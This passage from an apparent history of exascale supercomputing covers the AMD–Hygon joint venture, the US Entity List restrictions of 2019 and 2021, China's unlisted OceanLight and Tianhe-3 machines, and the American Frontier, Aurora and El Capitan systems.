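The accelerator was the weak point. Sugon planned for each accelerator in the full machine to perform 15 trillion operations per second. A node with two accelerators and two CPUs of about one trillion each would reach 32 trillion, and about 31,000 nodes would make an exaflop. Feldman estimated that the accelerators in the prototype delivered only about 6 trillion each, and Sugon was using half of them.

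All three prototypes were slower than Kahaner had expected. In April 2018 he had listed each at 5 petaflops, but none passed 3.2. A full exascale machine would have to be more than 300 times as fast. Feldman doubted that any team could build one by 2020 without an intermediate machine, and thought that even 2021 would be a significant accomplishment. He published that view seven months before the United States restricted Sugon, so the 2019 export controls can't explain all of the later delay.

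### AMD's Chinese joint venture

Hygon's processors originated in a deal that AMD announced in April 2016. *China Calling* (Smith, 2016) reported that AMD would supply its x86 designs and engineering help. Its partner THATIC, an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, would provide the money and the rest of the technical staff. According to AMD's annual report for 2019, the licence was worth $293 million, payable as the partners reached technical milestones, with royalties on later sales.

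The partners set up two companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*, AMD held 51% of Haiguang Microelectronics and 30% of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, which uses the name Hygon. Haiguang Microelectronics worked on producing the chips, and Hygon designed them for servers. THATIC owned the rest of both companies. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, was THATIC's majority owner and so gained access to a modern American processor design.

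AMD's deal became the subject of a public dispute in June 2019, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Pentagon officials had wanted AMD to submit it to the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. According to the newspaper, AMD had refused because it believed the committee had no authority over joint ventures. In its reply, printed in full in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, AMD said that it had briefed several agencies from 2015 onwards and that none had objected. It also said that the Commerce Department had told it the technology was not restricted, and that faster processors were already on sale. TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019) adds that the Treasury, which has the final say in such reviews, agreed that they did not cover the deal.

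AMD therefore seems to have followed the rules in force in 2016. Its point about faster processors is weaker, because a buyer does not learn how to design the next chip by purchasing one. AMD said it had protected its designs against that kind of use.

### The listings of 2019 and 2021

The Commerce Department cut off the venture that same month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) took effect on 24 June 2019 and named Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's exascale work. Sugon and the Jiangnan Institute were new to the list. NUDT was already on it, but the rule added an alias and more addresses to its entry and set a presumption of denial for licence applications. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added chip designers and four more national supercomputing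 centres in April 2021.

| Date | Organisations added | Stated reason | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT; national centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Tianhe machines believed to support nuclear explosive activities | Case by case |
| June 2019 | Sugon; Higon (THATIC); Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit (Hygon); Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Military users and ownership; for the three Haiguang firms, their ties to Sugon | Presumption of denial |
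| April 2021 | Tianjin Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Support for the Chinese military, its modernisation "and/or" programmes for weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

The bureau gave more specific reasons in 2019 than in 2021. In 2019 it said that Sugon had acknowledged having military customers and that a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned the Jiangnan Institute. It listed Higon and the two Haiguang companies as a "significant risk" because of Sugon's ownership of them, but did not accuse them of any military work. The 2021 notice gives one explanation for all seven organisations. Because it joins its allegations with "and/or", it is unclear whether the bureau suspected the Zhengzhou centre, for example, of weapons research or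 only of having military users.

The restrictions had expanded from individual machines to almost all Chinese government supercomputing. After April 2021 the list included seven of the eight national centres, all except Kunshan, and designers of both the Sunway and the Phytium processors. American suppliers also lost business. In *U.S. Targets China's Supercomputing Push With New Export Restrictions*, O'Keeffe (2019) named AMD, Intel and Nvidia among the companies that sold to Sugon.

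### What happened to the three projects

AMD stopped sending technology to the venture. It recorded $60 million in licence income in the first quarter of 2019, and the figure in its annual report for the whole year is the same, so it recorded no more after March. But Hygon kept what it had already learned. It told investors in a stock-market notice, printed in China Securities Journal (2022), that AMD no longer provided technical services and that Hygon had developed its later products on its own. It added that nothing had so far prevented it from using the designs it had licensed.

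Hygon's business grew quickly. It made its first annual profit in 2021, on revenue of 2.3 billion yuan, partly because it had begun to sell its accelerator in quantity. Sun and Wang (2024), analysts at a Chinese brokerage, put its revenue at 379 million yuan in 2019 and 6.01 billion in 2023.

Sugon's exascale machine fared worse. The company was to install a two-exaflop system at the Shenzhen centre in 2022. In November 2021, Kahaner told a conference that it would probably be late, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*. Qian had said earlier that year that Sugon would use a new version of the Hygon CPU with Hygon's accelerator, a change Kahaner did not expect the company to complete soon. Shenzhen had no exascale machine on the TOP500 until LineShine in 2026.

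By the same account, the other two projects, the new Sunway machine and Tianhe-3, had both passed an exaflop on HPL by late 2021, though neither appeared on the TOP500.

The listing threatened Phytium's manufacturing, because the company designed chips but relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. It did not automatically bar TSMC from doing so, since a chip made in Taiwan from a Chinese design came under American rules only if it had enough American content or was the direct product of certain American technology. But chip design software is largely American, and applications to license it to Phytium faced a presumption of denial. Phytium could no longer count on either its tools or its manufacturer for future chips. The listing probably came too late to affect Tianhe-3, which NUDT completed only six months later, in October 2021. NUDT must already have had most of the machine's processors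 when Phytium was listed.

### Did the listings slow China down or speed it up?

Sugon's project provides the best evidence that the American restrictions slowed China down. In 2018 Hygon could use only AMD's first-generation Zen design, which was too slow to power an exascale machine by itself. TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities* suggested that licences for the next two generations, or for AMD's graphics processors, would make such a machine possible. After June 2019 Hygon had no chance of getting those licences. It had to develop the successors itself, and Sugon's exascale machine, which depended on them, was delayed.

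The listing may not have been decisive, however. Shortly before it, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said at a trade show that the company was not licensing further designs to the venture. Sugon's accelerator was also far below its target in 2018, and the ministry had planned to pay for only two full machines. Large computers often run late even without an embargo. Intel had full access to American technology and still missed its 2018 date for the first Aurora.

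Others argue that the restrictions pushed China towards its own processors. Armstrong writes that every Chinese high-performance system since 2015 had used domestic processors because of American trade barriers, which gave Chinese chip manufacturing "a substantial boost". Asia Times similarly argues that sanctions did not stop two Chinese machines from passing an exaflop in 2021. NUDT fits this account best. It lost access to Intel accelerators in 2015, had a replacement in service two years later, and used a newer accelerator from the same family as the replacement in Tianhe-3.

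Armstrong's version is overstated. Tianhe-2A kept its Intel CPUs, and according to The Next Platform, Sugon built machines with mostly Intel and Nvidia parts for large Chinese institutions, including the national weather service. Sunway had been using its own processors since 2011, so the 2015 listing can't have been why it started. The exascale plan's requirement for domestic technology came after that listing, and the refusal to let Intel supply Tianhe-2 must have strengthened the case for it. But China had been funding processor research well before then.

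The three projects suggest that a listing did most harm to a team that still depended on American designs. NUDT had lost its supplier early enough to have an alternative by the time the exascale machines were due, and Sunway depended little on American designs. Sugon had chosen compatibility with American software and still depended on its licence in 2019. The teams finished in the order one would expect if dependence mattered, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of the controls from the teams' own strengths.

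The evidence for faster progress also concerns chip design much more than manufacturing. Qian admitted in 2018 that China was still catching up in making and packaging chips. In 2022 Hygon was still warning investors that shortages of wafers or factory capacity could hurt its business. The next American rules, in October 2022, restricted the manufacture of chips for Chinese supercomputers as well as the sale of finished chips.

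## China's exascale machines that were kept off the list, 2021 to 2025

In late October 2021, The Next Platform reported that two Chinese supercomputers had passed an exaflop on HPL that March, fifteen months before any machine did so on the TOP500. They were the new Sunway machine at the national centre in Wuxi, usually called OceanLight, and NUDT's Tianhe-3. China announced neither result, and neither machine has appeared on the list since. Outsiders' knowledge of them comes from a few informants, a conference talk and papers by scientists who have used them.

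### The reports of October and November 2021

OceanLight reportedly scored 1.05 exaflops on HPL, with a theoretical peak of 1.3 exaflops and a power draw of about 35 megawatts. That works out to about 30 billion operations per second per watt, the minimum in China's exascale plan. Tianhe-3 supposedly performed almost as well, but the report included no power figure for it.

The main source was an anonymous person in the United States with close knowledge of Chinese supercomputing. In a second article, in November, The Next Platform said it had first heard of the results in April, off the record, from a contact at a well-known Chinese site. The contact was unhappy that so much engineering work would get no recognition abroad. The editors took several more months to find confirmation. Neither article included benchmark output or a named witness.

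David Kahaner, who had followed the three Chinese projects since the prototype stage, gave similar figures on the record at the SC21 conference that November. According to Data Center Dynamics, he repeated the numbers for OceanLight but gave higher ones for Tianhe-3, with 1.3 exaflops on HPL and a peak of 1.7. The figures reportedly rose because NUDT had finished the machine only at the end of October, so the earlier ones described an incomplete system. HPCwire reported that several sources had corroborated Kahaner's main points. Some of those sources may also have talked to The Next Platform, so the two accounts may not be independent.

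Kahaner also said he had heard two days earlier that "the first Linpack run gave them these numbers". If that was Tianhe-3's first run, the machine can't have passed an exaflop in March, but he may have meant the first run on the completed machine. Either way, the March date is better supported for OceanLight than for Tianhe-3.

The editors of the TOP500 mentioned the reports in their November 2021 edition and noted that none of the Chinese systems had submitted an HPL result. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the benchmark and co-founded the list, was still waiting for results in 2022, when he told a reporter for the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that the systems' performance "remains a mystery". In 2023 he contradicted the 2021 reports, saying "They have not run the benchmarks" in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more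 supercomputer power than any other country*. But in 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the Chinese had faster machines and "just have not submitted the results", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. Dongarra knows what the list has received, but he would not necessarily know about a test whose results nobody sent him, so his 2023 remark is weak evidence that the runs never happened.

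### How OceanLight works

OceanLight is an enlarged and improved TaihuLight. Each node has one processor, the SW26010-Pro, with 390 cores. The chip keeps TaihuLight's grouping of one management core with 64 compute cores but has six groups instead of four. The designers also quadrupled the local memory of each compute core to 256 kilobytes. Programmers can use part of this memory as an automatic cache, which spares them some of the manual data handling that made TaihuLight hard to program. According to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the chip with a 14-nanometre process, well behind the best available elsewhere.

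Each compute core works on eight FP64 numbers at a time and can do a multiplication and an addition on each, or 16 operations per tick. A paper from 2023 gives the compute cores' clock rate as 2.25 billion ticks per second. The peak follows from these figures:

- 384 compute cores × 16 operations × 2.25 billion ticks = 13.824 trillion operations per second per processor
- 13.824 trillion × 107,520 nodes ≈ 1.49 × 10^18 operations per second

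This matches the published peak of 1.5 exaflops. Some sources give 14.03 trillion operations per processor, which would make the total 1.51 exaflops. The difference roughly equals what the six management cores would add if they also did arithmetic.

Reported node counts vary more. *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) gives over 108,960, while *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives 102,400. Even the lower count implies a peak of 1.42 exaflops. The Next Platform has speculated that China may have built a larger version, with a peak of 2.3 exaflops or more, but the largest published runs used no more than about 109,000 nodes. The location is also uncertain. Lockwood thinks the machine may be in Qingdao, which helped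 pay for the Sunway project, rather than in Wuxi.

The peak of 1.3 exaflops in the 2021 reports is therefore too low for the whole machine. It corresponds to about 94,000 nodes, so the operators may have run HPL on part of the system or at a lower clock rate. The reported score is 81% of 1.3 exaflops, but 71% of the whole machine's peak.

OceanLight's weak point is memory, as TaihuLight's was. The processor has no HBM, and its ordinary memory delivers 307 gigabytes per second, or about 38 billion eight-byte numbers a second. To stay busy, the cores have to use each number they fetch about 360 times, compared with 120 times on LineShine and fewer than 30 on Fugaku. HPL can reuse numbers that often, but many scientific programs can't.

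### Tianhe-3 is harder to pin down

Kahaner described a node with an Arm-based CPU from Phytium and a separate Matrix-2000+ accelerator. Recent papers describe a single processor, the MT-3000, that does both jobs. It has 16 general-purpose cores and four acceleration zones, each with 24 control cores and 384 simple arithmetic cores. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) puts the processor's efficiency at 45.4 billion FP64 operations per second per watt and reports that a 12-petaflop prototype system achieved 80% of its peak on HPL.

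The two descriptions may refer to different machines. Tom's Hardware associates the MT-3000 with a later system, Tianhe Xingyi, and the two-chip node with Tianhe-3. FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500* places Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, but other sources place it in Guangzhou. If people have used one name for two computers, that would explain why sources disagree about both the hardware and the city.

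The published peak has a problem of its own. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, who ran a simulation of reactor steel on Tianhe-3, describe it as having more than 110,000 nodes, with one MT-3000 each, and a peak of 1.6 exaflops. They rate the processor at up to 11.5 trillion operations per second:

- 110,000 nodes × 11.5 trillion ≈ 1.27 × 10^18 operations per second
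- 1.6 × 10^18 ÷ 11.5 trillion ≈ 139,000 nodes

"More than 110,000" could include 139,000, though it would be an odd way to put it. Both results are above an exaflop, but only the larger one is compatible with Kahaner's HPL score of 1.3 exaflops, since a machine can't exceed its peak. If the full system matched the prototype's 80% efficiency, a peak of 1.6 exaflops would give an HPL score of 1.28. That is close to Kahaner's figure and suggests that the node count is the imprecise number, provided that Kahaner and Han's team were describing the same machine.

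### What the scientific papers establish

*Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System*, a preprint from August 2021, publicly described OceanLight's new processor two months before the exascale report. Work on OceanLight received three of the six Gordon Bell nominations for 2021, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *2021 Gordon Bell Prize goes to Chinese researchers' exascale-powered quantum supremacy challenge*. Liu and colleagues won the prize for their simulation of quantum circuits.

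Their work was a response to a 2019 experiment by Google, whose Sycamore processor used 53 quantum bits, or qubits, to produce a million random samples in 200 seconds. Google estimated that Summit would need 10,000 years for the same task. To simulate a quantum circuit, Liu and colleagues represented it as a network of linked tables of numbers and multiplied the tables together until a single result was left. The intermediate tables would have been too large for any computer's memory, so the team cut some links and repeated the calculation for every combination of values the cut links could take. For the team's 100-qubit circuit, this meant about a billion separate calculations, which the processors could do independently before adding up the results.

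The 100-qubit run produced the paper's highest speeds, 1.2 exaflops in FP32 and 4.4 in mixed precision. The team counted only the operations the method needed, to avoid inflating these figures. The processors' counters gave totals 10% to 20% higher.

The paper's best-known claim, that OceanLight could reproduce Sycamore's work in 304 seconds, comes from a different run. Simulating Sycamore involved awkwardly shaped tables that kept the processors waiting for memory, and the machine reached only 4% of its FP32 peak. The team achieved the 304 seconds by storing numbers in FP16. According to an appendix, they calculated about two million closely related results, whereas Sycamore produces independent samples. A simple conversion to account for this difference multiplies the time by 2,000, to about seven days. *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer*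 (2021) also gives a time of up to a week, which is still a tiny fraction of 10,000 years.

Later papers add evidence from other kinds of program. Zhu and colleagues measured 5.91 petaflops on HPCG, the benchmark that depends on memory speed. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2023), only Fugaku and Frontier scored higher on the June 2023 list, and LUMI, in Finland, was third with 3.40. The *SC23 Proceedings* record that a team including researchers from Cambridge, Florida and Illinois simulated gas flow through a jet engine's turbine at 115.8 petaflops in FP64. *5 ExaFlop/s HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports a score on the mixed-precision version of HPL. Another group trained an AI model on most of the machine.

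| Program on OceanLight | Year | Nodes | Precision | Speed (petaflops) | Share of those nodes' peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-qubit circuit (Liu and colleagues) | 2021 | 107,520 | FP32 | 1,200 | 80% |
| 100-qubit circuit | 2021 | 107,520 | FP32 and FP16 | 4,400 | 75% |
| Sycamore circuit | 2021 | 107,520 | FP32 | 60.4 | 4% |
| HPCG (Zhu and colleagues) | 2021 | 108,960 | FP64 | 5.91 | 0.4% |
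| Turbine flow | 2023 | about 58,000 | FP64 | 115.8 | 14% |
| HPL-MxP (Lin and colleagues) | 2023 | over 100,000 | mixed | 5,000 | – |
| Rocket-engine flame (Guo and colleagues) | 2025 | 98,304 | FP32 | 439 | 32% |
| Rocket-engine flame | 2025 | 98,304 | mostly FP16 | 1,180 | 22% |

The flame simulation is especially useful because Guo and colleagues ran the same program on Fugaku, whose HPL score is public. On 73,728 of Fugaku's nodes, the program reached 187 petaflops in FP32, 37% of those nodes' peak. OceanLight ran it more than twice as fast, at a similar share of its peak. That result would be hard to get from a machine much smaller than the papers describe.

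Together the papers leave little doubt that OceanLight has over 100,000 working nodes and an FP64 peak of about 1.5 exaflops. None of them contains an HPL score, and the quantum simulation's 1.2 exaflops isn't comparable to one. The simulation used FP32 numbers, which take up half as much memory as FP64 numbers, and its billion independent calculations made little use of the network, while HPL sends data between nodes throughout the run. The fastest FP64 result in the table is about a ninth of an exaflop, on roughly half the machine.

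TaihuLight is a better guide to what OceanLight could do on HPL. It reached 93 petaflops, 74% of its peak of 125. At the same percentage, OceanLight would reach 1.10 exaflops, slightly more than its reported score of 1.05. That score is therefore plausible, though no outsider has checked it.

There is much less published evidence for Tianhe-3. Han and colleagues used at most 8,192 of its nodes, about 7% of the machine, with a combined peak of 94 petaflops. When they spread a fixed amount of work over 32 times as many nodes, the program ran 29 times faster, so the network works well at that scale. But their experiment doesn't show that NUDT has ever run all the nodes together.

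### The sceptics and the replies

In November 2021 Tom's Hardware published the most detailed case against the reports, *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers*. The article questions the HPL figures for both machines because processors usually work much faster in FP32 than in FP64, so a machine that had managed 1.05 exaflops in FP64 should have done far better than 1.2 exaflops in FP32. It also accuses the researchers of cheating on the quantum simulation by lowering the precision, and doubts that Chinese companies could build an exascale machine with acceptable power consumption.

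The argument about precision fails because the SW26010-Pro, unusually, has the same peak in FP64 and FP32, which The Next Platform lists as 14.03 trillion operations per second. Lockwood notes a source that gives twice as much for FP32, which would make the argument valid, but the scientific papers support the lower number. Liu and colleagues put the whole machine's FP32 peak at 1.5 exaflops, and the 32% that Guo and colleagues report for their FP32 run is correct only if the FP32 and FP64 peaks are equal. With equal peaks, 1.2 exaflops in one precision is compatible with 1.05 in the other.

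In the comments below the article, a reader answered the charge of cheating by noting that the Gordon Bell Prize allows mixed precision, that many entrants use it, and that the Chinese team stated openly what it had done. The reader added that most scientific programs reach a much smaller share of a machine's peak than HPL does. Sustaining 1.2 exaflops on such a program therefore doesn't show that the machine would score poorly on HPL, or that it would score well.

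The doubt about power has some basis. At the reported 35 megawatts, OceanLight would have exceeded the American limit of 30 and used far more electricity per operation than Frontier, which the TOP500 lists at 52.6 billion operations per second per watt. But the Chinese plan allowed for about 33 megawatts, which is close to the reported figure.

It is still fair to object that these reports rely on unnamed people, since an error or exaggeration by one well-placed source could have reached both The Next Platform and Kahaner. The papers limit how large such an error could be for OceanLight, because a machine with a 1.5-exaflop peak needs to reach only 67% of that peak on HPL to pass an exaflop. They limit it much less for Tianhe-3.

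### Who was first?

The answer depends on what counts as exascale, and four different machines have a claim.

| Criterion | First machine | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exaflop in a scientific program, at any precision | Summit, United States | 2018 | Scientific papers |
| An exaflop on the mixed-precision version of HPL | Fugaku, Japan | 2020 | Published benchmark result |
| An FP64 peak above an exaflop | OceanLight, China | 2021 | Scientific papers |
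| An exaflop on HPL, by any credible report | OceanLight, China | March 2021 | Unnamed sources and Kahaner |
| An exaflop on HPL, on the TOP500 | Frontier, United States | June 2022 | Result submitted to the list |

Summit is in the table because of its speed in low-precision arithmetic. In 2018 one team used it to analyse genetic data at 2.3 exaflops, doing much of the work in FP16. Fugaku qualifies in a second way, because its theoretical peak in FP32 is also above an exaflop. The TOP500 editors noted in 2021 that people often described it as the first exascale supercomputer for that reason.

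China has a strong claim to have reached exascale first by the criterion its government chose, a theoretical peak of one exaflop. OceanLight met that goal in 2021, when Frontier was still under construction. OceanLight was probably also first by the usual criterion, a sustained exaflop in FP64 on HPL, but Frontier was the first to demonstrate that performance publicly.

Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that the Chinese machines were also faster than Frontier. OceanLight's reported HPL score of 1.05 exaflops is below Frontier's November 2023 score of 1.194, so the claim depends on Tianhe-3 and on Kahaner's figure of 1.3.

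### When the submissions stopped

The best date for the withdrawal of China's fastest machines from the TOP500 is 2019, though some accounts say China withdrew in 2021 or 2023. HPCwire reported that entrants provisionally submitted two Chinese systems in 2019, with HPL scores of about 260 and 315 petaflops, and withdrew them before publication. Either would have taken first place from Summit, which had 148.6 petaflops. After that, no new Chinese machine appeared near the top until LineShine in June 2026.

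China's exascale machines were first missing from the list in 2021, when many people outside the field noticed their absence. China still had more systems on the list than any other country in 2022, according to the South China Morning Post story in which Dongarra called the exascale machines' performance a mystery. A system stays on the list until 500 others are faster, so a country's total falls slowly after it stops entering new machines. Later dates given for China's withdrawal, such as 2023, probably reflect this gradual decline rather than a new decision.

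China also did not publicize some large machines below the exascale level. Kahaner told the SC21 audience that China had several systems of 100 to 500 petaflops. Researchers have since openly used one such system, ORISE, which Han and colleagues describe as having 7,086 nodes and a peak of 200 petaflops. Its accelerators come from Hygon, which was to supply Sugon's exascale machine. They average about 7 trillion operations per second each, less than half the speed Sugon had planned for each accelerator in that machine.

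### Why China kept quiet

The engineers do not seem to have made the decision to keep the machines off the list. By April 2021, weeks after the HPL runs, The Next Platform's Chinese contact knew about the silence and was disappointed by it. In 2022 a scientist involved in the submissions said that they had been "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States. The South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* did not name the scientist, who had no permission to speak to the press. Both accounts suggest an instruction from above, but neither identifies who gave it.

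Fear of further sanctions is the most common explanation. In 2023, Ling, a journalist at the South China Morning Post, reported Dongarra's speculation that having the world's fastest computer might lead the United States to restrict the flow of technology to China even more. Asia Financial summarises his comments to the Wall Street Journal in the same way.

Such a fear would have been reasonable. American officials had used TaihuLight's first place to argue for a bigger exascale budget, and the Commerce Department had named the Tianhe machines when it restricted NUDT in 2015. Even after the listings of April 2021, China still had something to lose, because its chip manufacturers relied on imported equipment. The silence began two years before those listings, so they can't have caused it, but they may well have prolonged it.

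Keeping OceanLight off the TOP500 could hide very little technical information, because Chinese scientists went on publishing the processor's layout, the number of nodes and the speed of their programs in papers that the Commerce Department could read. But it did avoid the headlines that come with first place, which matter more to politicians than a conference paper does. The Next Platform's Chinese contact may have regretted the lost recognition, but the scientists got some from the Gordon Bell Prize.

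Another suggestion is that China kept the machines off the list because they were too inefficient. OceanLight needs a lot of power and performs poorly when a program depends on memory. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *New Chinese supercomputer built despite U.S. sanctions* (2023) attributes its speed to having nearly five times as many cores as Frontier, which requires more energy and space. But China had entered TaihuLight in 2016 despite the same weakness in memory and was proud of the result. An HPL score of 1.05 exaflops would also have been more than twice the 442 petaflops of Fugaku, which led the list in 2021. Zhu and colleagues even published OceanLight's HPCG result, which was its least flattering number.

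The people The Next Platform consulted suspected a tactical motive. Frontier was due on the November 2021 list with a higher score, so a Chinese entry in June might have led for only six months. But Frontier was late, and OceanLight would have held first place for a year. This motive fits 2021 better than 2019, when the two withdrawn machines could have led until Fugaku arrived in 2020.

The Next Platform also reported a more cynical theory, which it considered a little far-fetched. According to this theory, China left the competition to make the list a less convincing measure of who was ahead, because the United States and Europe were about to install several exascale machines and China could not expect to stay ahead of all of them. Dongarra acknowledged in 2022 that the missing machines had affected the list and distorted its historical record, but there is no evidence that anyone in China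 intended this.

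## Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, 2022 to 2025

The United States entered all three of its exascale machines in the TOP500, while China kept its own off the list. Frontier appeared in June 2022, Aurora in November 2023 using only half its nodes, and El Capitan in November 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had bought Cray in 2019 and taken over its share of the three contracts, so all three machines use Cray's Slingshot network to connect their nodes, though their processors differ considerably.

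### Frontier

HPE and AMD built Frontier at Oak Ridge. In May 2022 it reached 1.102 exaflops on the HPL benchmark, more than twice the previous leader's score, according to *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (2023).

A Frontier node has one 64-core CPU and four MI250X GPUs. Each GPU package contains two chips that software treats as separate GPUs. The architecture paper *Frontier* (2023) reports that the GPUs together can read their high-bandwidth memory at 13 terabytes per second, 64 times as fast as the CPU can read its ordinary memory. The link from the CPU to each GPU chip carries only 36 gigabytes per second in each direction. Programs therefore run faster if they load data into the GPUs' memory once and leave it there. For the same reason, the designers attached the network cards to the GPUs instead of the CPU, so messages between nodes don't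 have to pass through the CPU.

Slingshot is an extended form of Ethernet that delivers messages with less delay. Frontier's compute nodes form 74 groups with 32 switches each, in a layout called a dragonfly. Every switch links to every other switch in its group, and every group links to every other group. A message therefore needs at most three hops between switches: one inside its own group, one to the destination group and one inside that group.

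By November 2024 Frontier's score had risen by 23%, to 1.353 exaflops. Little of the increase came from new nodes. TOP500 counts 944 cores per node, so the listed total of 9,066,176 cores corresponds to 9,604 nodes, 2% more than the original 9,408. Power rose from 21.1 to 24.6 megawatts, which suggests the processors were running faster, and better software probably accounts for the rest of the gain. Oak Ridge has since expanded the machine to 9,856 nodes, according to *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026).

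### Frontier's hardware failures

Frontier could finish the benchmark well before scientists could rely on it for long calculations. In October 2022 Justin Whitt, the programme director of Oak Ridge's computing facility, said that a day-long run without a failure "would be outstanding". In insideHPC's *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge* (2022), he also declined to blame AMD's GPUs for most of the trouble, which he described as early faults in many kinds of parts. The Slingshot network had caused problems from late 2021 until spring 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Frontier supercomputer suffering daily hardware failures during testing*.

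Hagerty, Warner and Webb, in *Multi-stage Approach for Identifying Defective Hardware in Frontier*, describe how engineers looked for the causes of failures on Frontier. They ran a well-understood program repeatedly and investigated each failure. From September 2022 they used a molecular simulation that heavily loads the GPUs' memory. Of 50 one-hour runs on 4,096 nodes, 17 failed. After the team slowed the memory by a third, 11 of 50 failed. A drop was expected, but 50 runs are too few to rule out chance. Lowering the GPUs' power limit made little difference.

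The team switched to a cosmology program in June 2023. In two of the later rounds they ran 148 jobs, each on 2,500 nodes for about 80 minutes, and recorded 35 failures. Power faults, GPU memory, the network and persistently bad nodes caused 21 of them. If these faults are equally likely on every node, a program using the original 9,408 nodes would have one about every two and a half hours. The Exascale Computing Project (ECP) had set a limit of one fault a week. Programs regularly save their state and restart from the last saved copy after a fault, which takes extra time but makes long simulations possible.

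Over six months from October 2023, the team ran 1.9 million tests on idle nodes. Excluding failures from a suspected software bug, they found 451 failures, all on 99 nodes, or about 1% of the machine.

### Aurora

Intel led the contract for Aurora at Argonne, and its manufacturing problems set the machine back again. Intel had planned to make the GPU, Ponte Vecchio, with its 7-nanometre process, but announced in July 2020 that the process was late. That October the Department of Energy delayed Aurora by another six months and expected Frontier to be first. *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) says the finished GPU has more than 100 billion transistors on many small chips, made with several manufacturing processes. Intel completed the installation in June 2023, five years after the delivery date for the original design.

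Aurora has 10,624 nodes, each with two CPUs, six GPUs and eight network cards. *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025) reports that its network has nearly 85,000 cards and 5,600 switches, making it the largest Slingshot installation in the world.

*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aurora reached 0.585 exaflops in a benchmark run on 5,439 nodes in November 2023. In May 2024, it reached 1.012 exaflops on 9,234 nodes, just over the exascale threshold. In a run of that size, a brief fault on one network link can stall a whole column of processes, because they must regularly combine their results before any of them can continue. The engineers replaced the most sensitive of these group operations with direct messages between pairs of processes.

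Aurora opened to general users in January 2025. Argonne has submitted no HPL result since, preferring to use the machine for science, so Aurora has never had a listed score for all 10,624 nodes. At the per-node speed of its listed partial run, the full machine would reach about 1.16 exaflops.

### Why Aurora uses more power for less speed

Aurora reached 51% of its listed peak, compared with 66% for Frontier. Part of this difference comes from what the listed peak includes. TOP500 lists 9,264,128 cores for Aurora, exactly the number in all 10,624 nodes, although 1,390 of those nodes took no part in the run. Aurora achieved about 59% of the peak of the nodes it used. The listed peak also includes the CPUs' arithmetic, although the engineers used the CPUs mainly to manage the GPUs and the network. Late in the run, when little of the matrix was left to process, exchanging rows between nodes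 took longer than the arithmetic.

Aurora's high power consumption has a different cause, the low efficiency of its nodes. Aurora drew 38.7 megawatts, 57% more than Frontier. A single Aurora node, with no network traffic to slow it down, reaches 145 trillion operations per second within a 4-kilowatt limit, or 36 billion per watt. Frontier achieves 55 billion per watt across the whole machine. In the two machines' best runs, each Aurora GPU contributed about 18 trillion operations per second and each Frontier GPU about 35 trillion, although their design power limits are similar, at 500 watts for Aurora's GPUs and 560 for Frontier's.

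One decision in the design of Intel's GPU explains some of the gap. GPUs have vector units, which apply one operation to a row of numbers, and matrix units, which multiply small tables of numbers in one step. Intel's matrix units work only in lower precision, so its vector units do all the FP64 arithmetic. Allen and colleagues defend this design as better for a broad range of scientific programs. But HPL spends nearly all its time multiplying matrices, which AMD's GPU can do in FP64 on its matrix units.

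Aurora compares better with Frontier on scientific programs. Allen and colleagues, many of whom work for Intel, judged its GPU to be about as fast as Frontier's on the applications they tracked. Aurora's HPCG score of 5.61 petaflops understates its speed because the run used only 4,096 nodes. If speed rose in proportion to node count, the whole machine would score about 14.6 petaflops, slightly more than Frontier's 14.05.

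### El Capitan and its shared memory

HPE and AMD built El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL). The laboratory first had to increase its power supply from 45 to 85 megawatts, enough to run two exascale machines at once. *Scaling El Capitan* (Hill, 2025) dates that work to between March 2020 and May 2022, and LLNL (2024) puts its cost at $100 million. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) records that HPE delivered the nodes between March and May 2024 and that the laboratory accepted the machine in October. El Capitan took first place on the TOP500 list in November with 1.742 exaflops. TOP500 (2025) reports a new measurement of 1.809 exaflops.

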